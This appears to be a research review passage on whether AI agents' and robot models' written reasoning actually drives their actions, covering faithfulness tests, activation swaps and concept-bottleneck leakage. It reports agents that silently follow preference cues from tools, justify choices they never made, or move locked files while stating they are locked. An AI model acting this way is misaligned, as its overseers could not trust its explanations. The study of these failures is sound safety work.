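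Their remedy keeps the reasoning text only when both the scene and the robot's motion change noticeably. They also train the model to imitate the specialist on robot data and the version with reasoning on general data. Success rose to 61.0%, above the specialist's. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored the match between actions and reasoning at 51.0, up from 43.3. So agreement improved when the losses competed less. But the judge's score for the actions themselves rose more, from 48.6 to 64.8, and a robot that does the right thing more often will match a sensible plan more often, whether or not it uses the plan.

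### Blocked gradients and split backbones

Driess and colleagues deal with interference by controlling which losses may change the backbone. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early corrections can damage what the backbone has already learned. Their method inserts a stop-gradient, written sg, wherever the expert attends to the backbone. The expert's attention output is

*E*ₐ = *P*ₐᵦ sg(*V*ᵦ) + *P*ₐₐ *V*ₐ,

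where *V*ᵦ and *V*ₐ are states from the backbone and the expert, and the *P* terms are attention weights. The stop-gradient passes the numbers on unchanged but sends no correction back. The formula for the attention weights contains another one.

The action expert can therefore still read the backbone's states at run time, but those states now contain different information, because the expert can no longer train the backbone to compute features that only the expert needs. The backbone still trains on tokenized actions, so it can develop features that help with movement but have no role in the text. When the backbone was frozen, which cut it off from action data altogether, the robot scored 0% on folding shirts.

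The stop-gradient made robots better at following instructions. Told to put a spoon in a bin, π0, which has no stop-gradient, grasped a piece of rubbish instead, while the new model picked up the spoon. Adding general image-and-text data to the training also produced good instruction following without a stop-gradient. But these tests only covered how robots respond to the user's words, and a robot that follows instructions better may still explain its actions badly.

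Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, separate the weights as well. They start with two identical copies of a vision-language model, freeze one, and train the other on robot actions alone. The trainable copy attends to its own states and the frozen copy's, but the frozen copy attends only to its own. The action expert receives the trainable copy's states.

They chose this design because ordinary robot training had ruined the model's answers to general questions. On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%, and mixing in an equal amount of general data did not prevent a steep decline. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score far above 0.04%, and the model must have stopped producing usable answers. This doesn't prove that it stopped representing the objects.

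Using two copies raised the average success of a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 52.5% to 58.4% on four simulated tasks. A single 7-billion-parameter backbone from the same family had 44.8% average success, so the extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gain.

The split limits what the model's explanations can cover. Only the frozen copy can still generate sensible text, and it has no access to the robot's joint positions or to anything the trainable copy computes. Both the text and the action can draw on the frozen copy's representation of the scene, so the text could correctly describe a cup that influenced the movement. But if the trainable copy chose the cup because it was closer to the gripper, the frozen copy would have no internal trace of that choice to report.

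### Changing the feature behind the action

To test directly for shared computation in the braking example, a researcher would look for a pattern in the model's internal states that distinguishes braking from driving on, then alter it and confirm that the planned path changes. The model would then write its explanation again from the altered states, with the image unchanged. If both outputs depend on the same decision, the explanation should no longer give a reason for braking.

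To check that the edit didn't just disrupt the model, the researcher should make an equally large change in a random direction and confirm that the explanation stays the same. In an explain-first design, the edit could affect the action through the words, so the researcher must also measure the action with the original words held fixed. The edited pattern must represent the choice to brake rather than the sight of a pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian from the early states is much like erasing the pedestrian from the image, and it can change both outputs even if the network computes them separately after that point.

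Several studies have altered a model's internal states without measuring the effect on both its words and its actions. Häon and colleagues changed how robots moved, and *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushed a robot's internal states towards those typical of successful attempts, but neither experiment tested an explanation. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an edit made a navigation model write out its reasoning more often, but this doesn't show whether the reasoning fits the movement.

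In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the words and actions of a driving model and a robot model. They found that internal changes that changed the action left the words almost unchanged.

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, mainly tested how a model's internal representations of words affect its action. They studied Galaxea G0.5, a two-armed robot model that seems a good candidate for shared computation because one network generates a single sequence: a plan in words, then a token that selects an arm, then tokens that encode the movement. They used a "lens", a method that estimates which words an internal state is about to produce, and swapped the parts of the states that stood for "left" and "right".

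The swap changed the side in 88% of the plans that named one. It stopped 31% of the 35 reaches but redirected none to the other arm. Changing "left" to "right" in the instruction, or the reverse, redirected only 29%, so the model was hard to redirect in general, but the swap's rate was still clearly lower.

They then forced the plan and the arm token to name the other side, which alone made the other arm reach in 9% of cases. The model's recurrent blocks carry a running summary of the sequence in memory. When they also replaced this memory with the memory from an instruction naming the other hand, the other arm reached in 60% of cases. Replacing the states used by the attention blocks instead gave 17%. Recurrent memory from an instruction that named neither hand gave 29% or 34%, depending on the wording, so part of the effect came from removing information about the original hand rather than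 adding information about the other one.

To locate the two routes, they copied the output of selected blocks from a run with the changed instruction into the original run, and measured what share of the instruction's effect each copy reproduced. The shares need not add up to 1, because the blocks carry overlapping information.

| Blocks copied | Effect on the plan's words | Effect on the movement tokens |
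|---|---|---|
| All 6 attention blocks | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| All 18 recurrent blocks | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The words thus depend more on attention and the movement more on recurrence, but the recurrent blocks also reproduce almost half of the effect on the words. The recurrent blocks' larger effect on movement may also partly reflect their number, since there are three times as many of them as attention blocks. In a related test on other recordings, six randomly chosen recurrent blocks carried 0.33 of the effect on movement, close to the 0.37 for the six attention blocks. The evidence that attention matters more for the words is therefore stronger than the evidence that recurrence matters more for movement.

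Robot training may have caused the split, but the experiment cannot show whether it did. The language model that G0.5 probably started from followed a forced plan in 96% of cases on a text task, while G0.5's reach followed a forced plan in 6% of cases. The two models were tested on different tasks, and G0.5's backbone can no longer do the text task. The researchers also decoded the planned movements without running them on a robot.

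Palnitkar and Kurdydyk fixed the side in the plan before they redirected the arm through the recurrent memory, so their experiment cannot show whether the model would have changed its words to match. A more direct test would run the same memory swap while the model writes its plan freely, and count the cases in which the plan and the arm switch sides together.

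## Does an agent's stated reason govern what it does next?

A language-model agent has no action expert and no separate head for actions. One decoder writes a passage of reasoning and then a command, a search query or a move in a game. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, write the output at step *t* as

*z*ₜ = [reasoningₜ ; *a*ₜ].

A short program searches this text for its last phrase of the form "ACTION=X" and carries out X. The same weights produce the reasoning and the action, and every token of the action can attend to all of the reasoning and also to the prompt, which holds the task and the history so far. The agent is therefore an explain-first design with a bypass path, like AutoVLA. It is easier to test than a car because an experimenter can overwrite the reasoning and check whether the action changes.

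### Game-playing agents with separate explanations

Some earlier agents had a separate output for explanations. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built one for Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played, then trained a translation network to turn the agent's state and action into similar sentences. The network explains an action the agent has already chosen, and its sentences are never fed back to the agent, so this is an act-first design. People found the sentences more satisfying than other kinds of explanation, which is a measure of plausibility. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied the generator's inputs to produce different styles of reason, so two generators could explain the same jump differently even though the agent had not changed.

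The agents in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) learn to predict explanations as well as to act. Their actions do not take the explanations as input, but learning to predict them still changes what the agents learn. In a set of 3D tasks, explanations of objects' properties helped more than explanations of rewards. When the agents had to learn to experiment, they learned nothing on the hard levels without explanations of rewards, and adding explanations of properties helped further.

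*Thought Cloning* (2023) does give the words a route to the action. A thought generator writes a sentence based on the mission, the observations and its earlier thoughts. An action generator then computes

*p*(*a*ₜ | mission, observations, thoughtₜ).

The action generator also receives the mission and the observations, so it can choose an action without relying on the thought. The researchers compared the agent with a nearly identical network trained without the loss for imitating thoughts, and they attribute their results to the thought data. As with the robot models trained on reasoning text, this comparison shows what the thoughts contribute to training, but not whether the action follows them.

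### Asking the agent afterwards

If a user asks an agent why it issued a command, the model writes its explanation in a new pass, with the command already in its prompt, so the explanation can't have influenced the command. Wu's experiment with false accounts showed that some models will justify a choice they never made.

The answer may also draw on different information. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two Qwen models a small file system in which some files are locked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasionally, a background job switches a file's lock and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 1.4 to 2.3% when it reasoned first.

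Most of these violations did not come from losing track of the switches. Of the 112 that involved log files, 106 concerned files that the history explicitly described as locked, with no switch since. Yet when Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model directly whether such files were locked, it answered almost perfectly. An agent could therefore move a locked file and, when asked, correctly say that the file is locked. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar cases in a simulated maze, where the model reported that a wall blocked one direction and chose that direction anyway.

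Mouseli and Moayedi copied internal states from a run with a locked file into a run with an unlocked one to see where the command and the answer to a direct question get their information. For the command, copying the states at the history positions reproduced up to 57% of the difference between the runs. For the direct question, most of the effect came through the positions of the question itself. The prompts may explain part of this contrast. A question that names the file and its lock gives the network several positions where it can gather information about the lock, while the prompt for a command adds only "CMD:".

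### Cutting short, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard tests of written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning in four ways: cutting it short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with dots. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy and dots did not improve it, so neither the exact wording nor the extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning.

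On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than it changed the larger model's. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. The same explanation fits an example in *Project Ariadne* (2026), which forced an agent to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one, probably because the model had already learned that answer.

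An agent can rely on memorized answers less often, because the right command depends on the current situation. But removing an agent's reasoning can make the content of that reasoning seem more important than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Without any reasoning, the original model intervened almost every time, and neutral filler text also pushed it towards intervening. Restoring the first half of its reasoning brought its decisions back towards normal. Compared with filler, the content of the reasoning had a modest effect.

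Okcu and colleagues studied when an agent settles on a move. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the agent stated a decision in its reasoning, its preferred move had almost always stopped changing earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports the same pattern for nine models answering benchmark questions.

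The second half of the reasoning may still influence the choice, which remained sensitive to text. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the prompt's own move 0.13 to 0.17. They also inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The inserted assertions name a move, so their effect shows that the action follows a stated decision but doesn't establish that it follows a stated reason.

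Mouseli and Moayedi came closer to separating the two. They wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let Qwen3-8B reason about each, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, nearly as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). But when they edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair.

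The command therefore seems to follow the plan in the text rather than the fact offered to support it. The fact may still have shaped the plan when the model wrote it. Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes allows for this, because the model writes the rest of its reasoning after the edit. Editing the lock statement and then letting the agent continue would show whether changing the reason changes the plan.

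Giving the model accurate facts also helped less than letting it reason. When Mouseli and Moayedi put a correct table of all the locks directly before the command, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% after its own reasoning and 49% with neither the table nor reasoning.

In a harder version, the file's lock switched once after the opening description, so the agent had to work out whether the file was currently locked. The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file, out of 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

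| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the opposite state | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Qwen3-8B's actions followed the supplied reasoning in both directions. Swapping the reasoning made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file whichever reasoning it was given. In a related test, Qwen3.5-9B often checked a file's status before doing anything else, so there may have been few moves for the reasoning to change.

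An agent's earlier reasoning can also affect its actions after that reasoning has gone out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an announced switch then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent still moved the file in 31 cases when the note was in its prompt and in 10 when it was not. Fresh reasoning made it more responsive to the announcement, but it still moved the file in 21 cases when the note was in its prompt.

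Training can make an agent less likely to follow bad reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible argument for the wrong one of two actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The original model took the wrong action in 81.75% of 400 cases, and the trained model did so in 28.25%. The trained model's actions may still depend just as much on its words, because it could continue writing after the inserted argument and may have written an objection and followed that. Removing the trained model's own reasoning lowered its accuracy from 86.50% to 80.75%.

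### Correct values, wrong conclusion

Schmied and colleagues studied what they call the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out what to do and then does something else. Their agent sees several coloured buttons, each of which pays random rewards around an unknown average. They instructed Gemma 2 27B to use a standard rule that gives each button the score

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

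where *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed that button and *t* is the total number of presses. The second term favours buttons it has rarely tried, and an untried button has an infinite score. The agent should always press the button with the highest score.

In 87% of cases, the model's scores put the right button first. When they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice, so these shares are approximate, but the gap between the model's scores and its choices is large by either figure.

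The one example the paper prints suggests that "knowing-doing gap" is a misleading name, because the model's error came between its scores and its stated conclusion, not between the conclusion and the action. The model gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then wrote, incorrectly, that green had the highest score, and pressed green. If other cases are similar, comparing only the final sentence with the action would reveal no discrepancy.

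Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in poker. The agents write a line that begins "DECISION" and then the action. These disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program extracted the decision from free text, the measured disagreement was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, but most of these cases were errors by the program, which picked up options the model had mentioned and rejected. The low rates only measure agreement, and because the decision line comes shortly before the action, the model has little to do except repeat a word.

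The step from reasoning to decision went wrong more often. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to break even. It restated the rule to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points, but then only called because the hand was "marginal". Wang found 218 such decisions, in which the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct but the decision did not follow. The model was too cautious in 99.5% of them. Random errors in comparing two numbers would have made it too cautious in some cases and too aggressive in others, so some other influence was overriding the rule. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

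Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its reasoning and chose a button, and the reward adjusted the probability of the whole output, including the reasoning. After training, both models lost less reward through poor choices. The smaller one also tried more of the buttons, with coverage up by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured that gap on the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, and a trained model could explore more without getting better at following its own calculations. Reasoning did matter for learning, since the 2-billion-parameter model trained without it barely matched the untrained version that used reasoning.

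### Planting a cue

A planted cue, like the words Atanasova and colleagues inserted, tests whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) adapted this test to the way agents receive information. Each of their 5,000 prompts contains a user's request for a view on a question, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It is either an explicit summary of the user's preference or raw material from which the model has to infer it.

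They counted how often an answer sided with the user although the reasoning recorded no decision to take the user's preference into account:

silent following = following rate × (1 − share of followers that record the decision).

In all 15 open-weight models, silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent following increased for cues in the user's message.

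Some of the answers that matched a cue without mentioning it may have matched by chance. Across the four combinations of place and form, answers matched the cue 43 to 58% of the time. Each question has two sides, and the cues favour each side equally often, so a model that ignored the cue would still match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by keeping only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without a cue. If cues from tools have less influence, more of the matches there are accidental, with no influence to disclose. The test also does not show whether an agent would hide what led it to choose a particular tool, because the model was answering questions and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves.

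### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a hint changes a model's choice but the reasoning never mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats such a case as a sign that information bypassed the reasoning on its way to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A hint can lead a model to write a one-sided argument, and the answer can then follow from that argument, so the hint affects the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there.

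They tested this by changing the hint and the reasoning separately, as one could do with the erased truck and the driving model's sentence. The direct effect is how much adding a hint to the question raises the probability of the hinted answer when the original reasoning is kept. The effect through the reasoning is how much that probability rises when the question has no hint but the original reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote when given the hint.

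When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect through the reasoning was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, although that reasoning did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the effect through the reasoning when hidden data in the prompt gave away the answer, but the effect through the reasoning was larger when black squares marked the answer.

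This rules out the view that an unmentioned hint always affects the answer without going through the text. It is weaker evidence that the argument in the text determined the answer. Lanham and colleagues observe that a model almost always states its answer in the last steps of its reasoning. If those steps name the hinted answer, the model may just repeat it, and the hint's effect through the reasoning would be large even if the preceding argument made no difference.

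Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For the other hints, extra samples hardly raised that chance for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that a single explanation leaves things out for lack of space. *From Plausible to Actionable* likewise argues that one run is not definitive evidence about a model whose outputs vary. Someone supervising an agent, though, has only the one explanation it wrote before acting.

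The dispute is partly about what "faithful" should mean. If an agent's stated reasoning leaves out a hint, that doesn't show that the action was independent of the reasoning. But the omission can mislead a reader who wants to know why the agent acted, even when every sentence influenced the result. Suppose a model finds an email revealing the user's politics, writes five arguments for the side the user favours and then follows them. Its answer depends on those arguments, but the user would still have wanted to know about the email.

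## Can the action be forced to pass through the words?

An action decoder that receives camera input can produce an action without using the explanation. Removing that input creates a strict chain, in which the action has to depend on the words.

The words may still give a false reason, because they can encode a decision already made, just as sentence templates in e-SNLI can reveal the answer. A car's network could decide to brake because the car was already slowing, and write "a pedestrian is crossing" whenever it has decided to brake. The car would pass every overwriting test, although no pedestrian influenced its decision. The chain that Foutter and colleagues use to define faithfulness allows this because its first term, *p*(*z*₁ | *o*), lets the scene description depend on the image in any way.

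### Concept bottlenecks

A list of scores is easier to study than a sentence, because it is hard to measure what a sentence conveys through its phrasing. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that first score a fixed list of features chosen by people, called concepts, and then compute their answer from those scores alone. Some graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and others identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

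Let *g* be the part that turns an image *x* into concept scores, and *f* the part that turns scores into an answer. The training data contain the true concepts *c* and the correct answer *y*. Joint training minimizes

*L* = *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* *L*(*g*(*x*), *c*),

while the other two methods train *g* on the concepts alone. The table compares all three with two networks that have no bottleneck. The X-ray error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

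| Training method | How the parts learn | Bird error (%) | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *g* learns the concepts, *f* learns from the true concepts | 24.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | *g* learns the concepts and stays fixed, *f* learns from its scores | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Joint | *g* and *f* minimize the combined loss | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| No concepts | One network learns the answer from the image | 17.5 | 0.441 |
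| Shared trunk | The concepts are a second output that the answer does not use | 16.2 | 0.425 |

The bottleneck made the networks less accurate on birds but not on X-rays. It also let people correct the concepts. Supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The shared-trunk network had the lowest bird error, but correcting one of its concepts could not change its answer.

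One joint model, trained with *λ* at only 0.01, graded X-rays slightly worse when it received the true concepts. The drop may be partly harmless, since *f* had learned from predicted scores and the true values looked different. But Koh and colleagues also found that this model's scores matched the true concepts less well, so *f* had probably learned to use other information in the scores.

### How a score carries extra information

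Joint training lets the answer's loss change the concept scores. Suppose a driving network scores the concept "pedestrian" 0.95 when it should brake hard and 0.80 when it should brake gently. Both scores count as a correct "yes" because they are above 0.5, but the difference between them lets *f* produce the right braking. If the two cases are equally common, the lower score adds an average of 0.086 to the concept loss, which is −ln(score) here. The difference can reduce the answer's loss by up to ln 2, or 0.693, so using it can lower the total loss unless *λ* is above about 8. With scores of 0.95 and 0.94, that limit would be about 130.

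Researchers call this leakage. It also occurs without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no". They first trained a network to score the concepts, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. The true answers would allow 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. A score varies with how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it contains information about the image even when the concept is irrelevant.

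Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the joint model had scores for only two. It still predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached only 0.875, so the joint model's two scores also contained information about the third concept.

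Accuracy does not reveal this. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two joint models that classified images of simple shapes. Both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers inserted the true concepts, one model was unaffected and the other lost 67 percentage points. They measure leakage for each concept as

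leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *ĉ* is the predicted score, *I* is the information one quantity gives about another, and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer. Leakage fell as they raised *λ* but levelled off above zero, as the example with ever closer scores would suggest.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, uses the same measure. But a low value can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.052 and a design called ECBM had 0.002. ECBM scored low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from the concepts.

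### Closing the leak or controlling it

The simplest remedy is to round each score to "yes" or "no" before passing it on. On a task for which the concepts contain no relevant information, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports 85.6% accuracy with unrounded scores and 49.5% with rounded ones. But rounding doesn't always stop leakage, because a list of 112 yes-or-no values has 2¹¹² possible patterns, more than enough to encode a species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digit images.

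Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead add a training penalty that, for yes-or-no concepts, pulls every score towards one fixed value for "yes" and another for "no". In the braking example, it would pull 0.95 and 0.80 together. They tested it by having a network name an object's shape from concepts that described most of its other properties. In an ordinary joint model, the scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a property not on the list. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy on the shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The concepts contained little information about shape, so nearly all of the original accuracy had come from leakage. On birds, where the concepts are more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

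*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should accept some leakage because real concept lists are rarely complete. Its bird classifier had 22 concepts and 500 extra activations with no assigned meaning. An added loss term trained it to answer correctly when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, so it learned to use the concepts as well as the extra activations. The classifier reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the concepts, and it still responded well to corrections.

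For each species, he also compared the five inputs with the largest weights to those in the concept-only model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 2.0 when he left out the added loss. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the answer, but not that they account for most of it, because many small weights among the 500 activations can together outweigh five large ones. The extra activations bypass the concepts, so a user who reads the 22 concepts can't tell what those activations contributed to the answer.

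The newest tests look for leakage by making the concepts useless. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels between images and retrains each model. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting information some other way. The paper's own model, which represents how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, whose scores are continuous, leaked strongly.

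Even without leakage, a concept score can be right for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of an image affected each score and found that accurate scores did not necessarily come from the features they were named after. For example, a network could correctly report a bone spur by relying on some other sign of arthritis.

Agents can have a concept bottleneck too. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), agents in a cooking game chose their actions through concept estimates. Replacing these estimates with the true concept values lowered the agents' performance very slightly, which the paper takes as a sign of some leakage.

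### A decoder too weak to ignore the words

Another option is to leave the bypass path open but limit the decoder's ability to use it. In *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, Latcinnik and Berant (2020) trained one language model to write a few words about a question and a second network to choose among five answers. They gave the first model no explanations to imitate, so the only training signal for the words was whether they led to the right answer.

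When the second network was another large language model with access to the question, it did not use the words, and its accuracy was 70.0% with or without them. The researchers then replaced it with a very simple classifier that never receives the question. The classifier compares each generated word with each word in an answer, using numerical representations of both, and picks the answer with the highest average match. This forces the choice to depend on the generated words, but accuracy was at best 58.0%. A similar model that passed on internal states instead of words reached 63.7%, and an unrestricted model reached 71.0%.

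Training both classifiers together recovered most of the lost accuracy. The strong classifier then reached 70.9%, but fell to 60.7% when the researchers blanked out the words. Like other deletion tests, this shows that the classifier needed some text, but not that it used the text's meaning.

When the answer has to pass through the generated words, those words tend to be guesses at the answer instead of reasons for it. Asked what would use a musical instrument, one model wrote "band orchestra music concert sing", and the correct answer was "orchestra". The generator learned to write such guesses because the simple classifier rewards words that resemble the answer.

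Latcinnik and Berant warn that the two networks could also coordinate and give words new meanings. To prevent this, they tried a penalty for straying from the original language model's word choices. With three-word texts, the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 51.3%.

### Robots that follow short commands

Robot designers often place a short instruction between two levels of control. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, trained a model to predict a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then an action:

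*p*(phrase | image, task) · *p*(action | image, task, phrase).

A program wrote the training phrases from the robot's recorded movements, so they describe what the arm did more reliably than human labels would, but they don't explain why the arm did it. RT-H outperformed its predecessor RT-2, which has no such phrases, by 15%, and it succeeded almost every time when people corrected the phrases during a task.

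*Hi Robot* (2025) gives the two levels to separate models. One interprets the user's request and writes short commands, and the other runs at a faster rate and carries them out. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes the lower level of such systems in general as *p*(action | observation, instruction). The lower level still receives camera images, so it can act on those and ignore the command.

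*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The experimenters placed robot models in simulated scenes the models had seen in training and gave them a new but feasible instruction, such as picking up an object that had previously been in the background. A planner's commands would reach the model in the same form as the experimenters' instructions. The last column shows success on ordinary training tasks when the model received no instruction at all.

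| Model | Did the new task (%) | Did the familiar task instead (%) | Ordinary tasks, no instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

Lack of skill could explain failures on the new tasks that involved unfamiliar objects, but not why the robots so often completed the familiar task instead. On one group of tasks, removing the familiar object from the scene raised average success on the new instruction from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models did use instructions when the scene alone did not show which task to do. On tasks that all take place in the same scene, success without an instruction was 10.2% or lower.

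Fang and colleagues strengthen the effect of the instruction by computing the action twice, with it and without it:

action = *a*(without) + *ω* [*a*(with) − *a*(without)].

Setting *ω* to 1 gives the ordinary action, and a higher value exaggerates the difference the words made. When a separate model supplied the action without words, π0.5's success rate on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method can't help where the words make no difference to the action, because the term in brackets is then zero.

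A model can act on a word without understanding it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that moved downward in response to "red", wherever the red object was. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) likewise describes instructions that retrieve a familiar movement and override what the camera shows. Cutting off the decoder's access to the camera would make this worse, because the decoder would have only the word to act on.

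### Hiding part of the input

A designer can also remove only the information that lets the decoder act without using the words. In *HSC-VLA* (2026), a planner chooses the next subgoal and marks regions of the scene to ignore. The action model receives the subgoal, the robot's own state and the filtered image. This removes distractions but also lets the planner communicate its choice through the image. If the filter leaves only a cup visible, the arm may reach for the cup regardless of the subgoal.

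Removing a shortcut can also remove information the decoder needs. Song and colleagues' driving models planned much worse when they weren't given the car's speed and past positions.

Changing the training data avoids that problem. If the same image appears with several instructions and a different action for each, the action can no longer be predicted from the image alone. *CAST* (2025) adds such examples to existing robot data. When several objects made more than one task plausible, the resulting model succeeded twice as often as a standard one.

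### What a language-only channel loses

In RT-H, Hi Robot and π0.5, the lower level still sees the camera images, so their success rates don't show what a robot would lose without them. Results from the concept models suggest that the loss depends on how much of the task the words cover. The loss was zero for arthritis grades, which doctors assign using the same ten concepts, and 26 percentage points for birds when the model had only 22 concepts. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' strict chain, incomplete explanations similarly reduced accuracy on common-sense questions.

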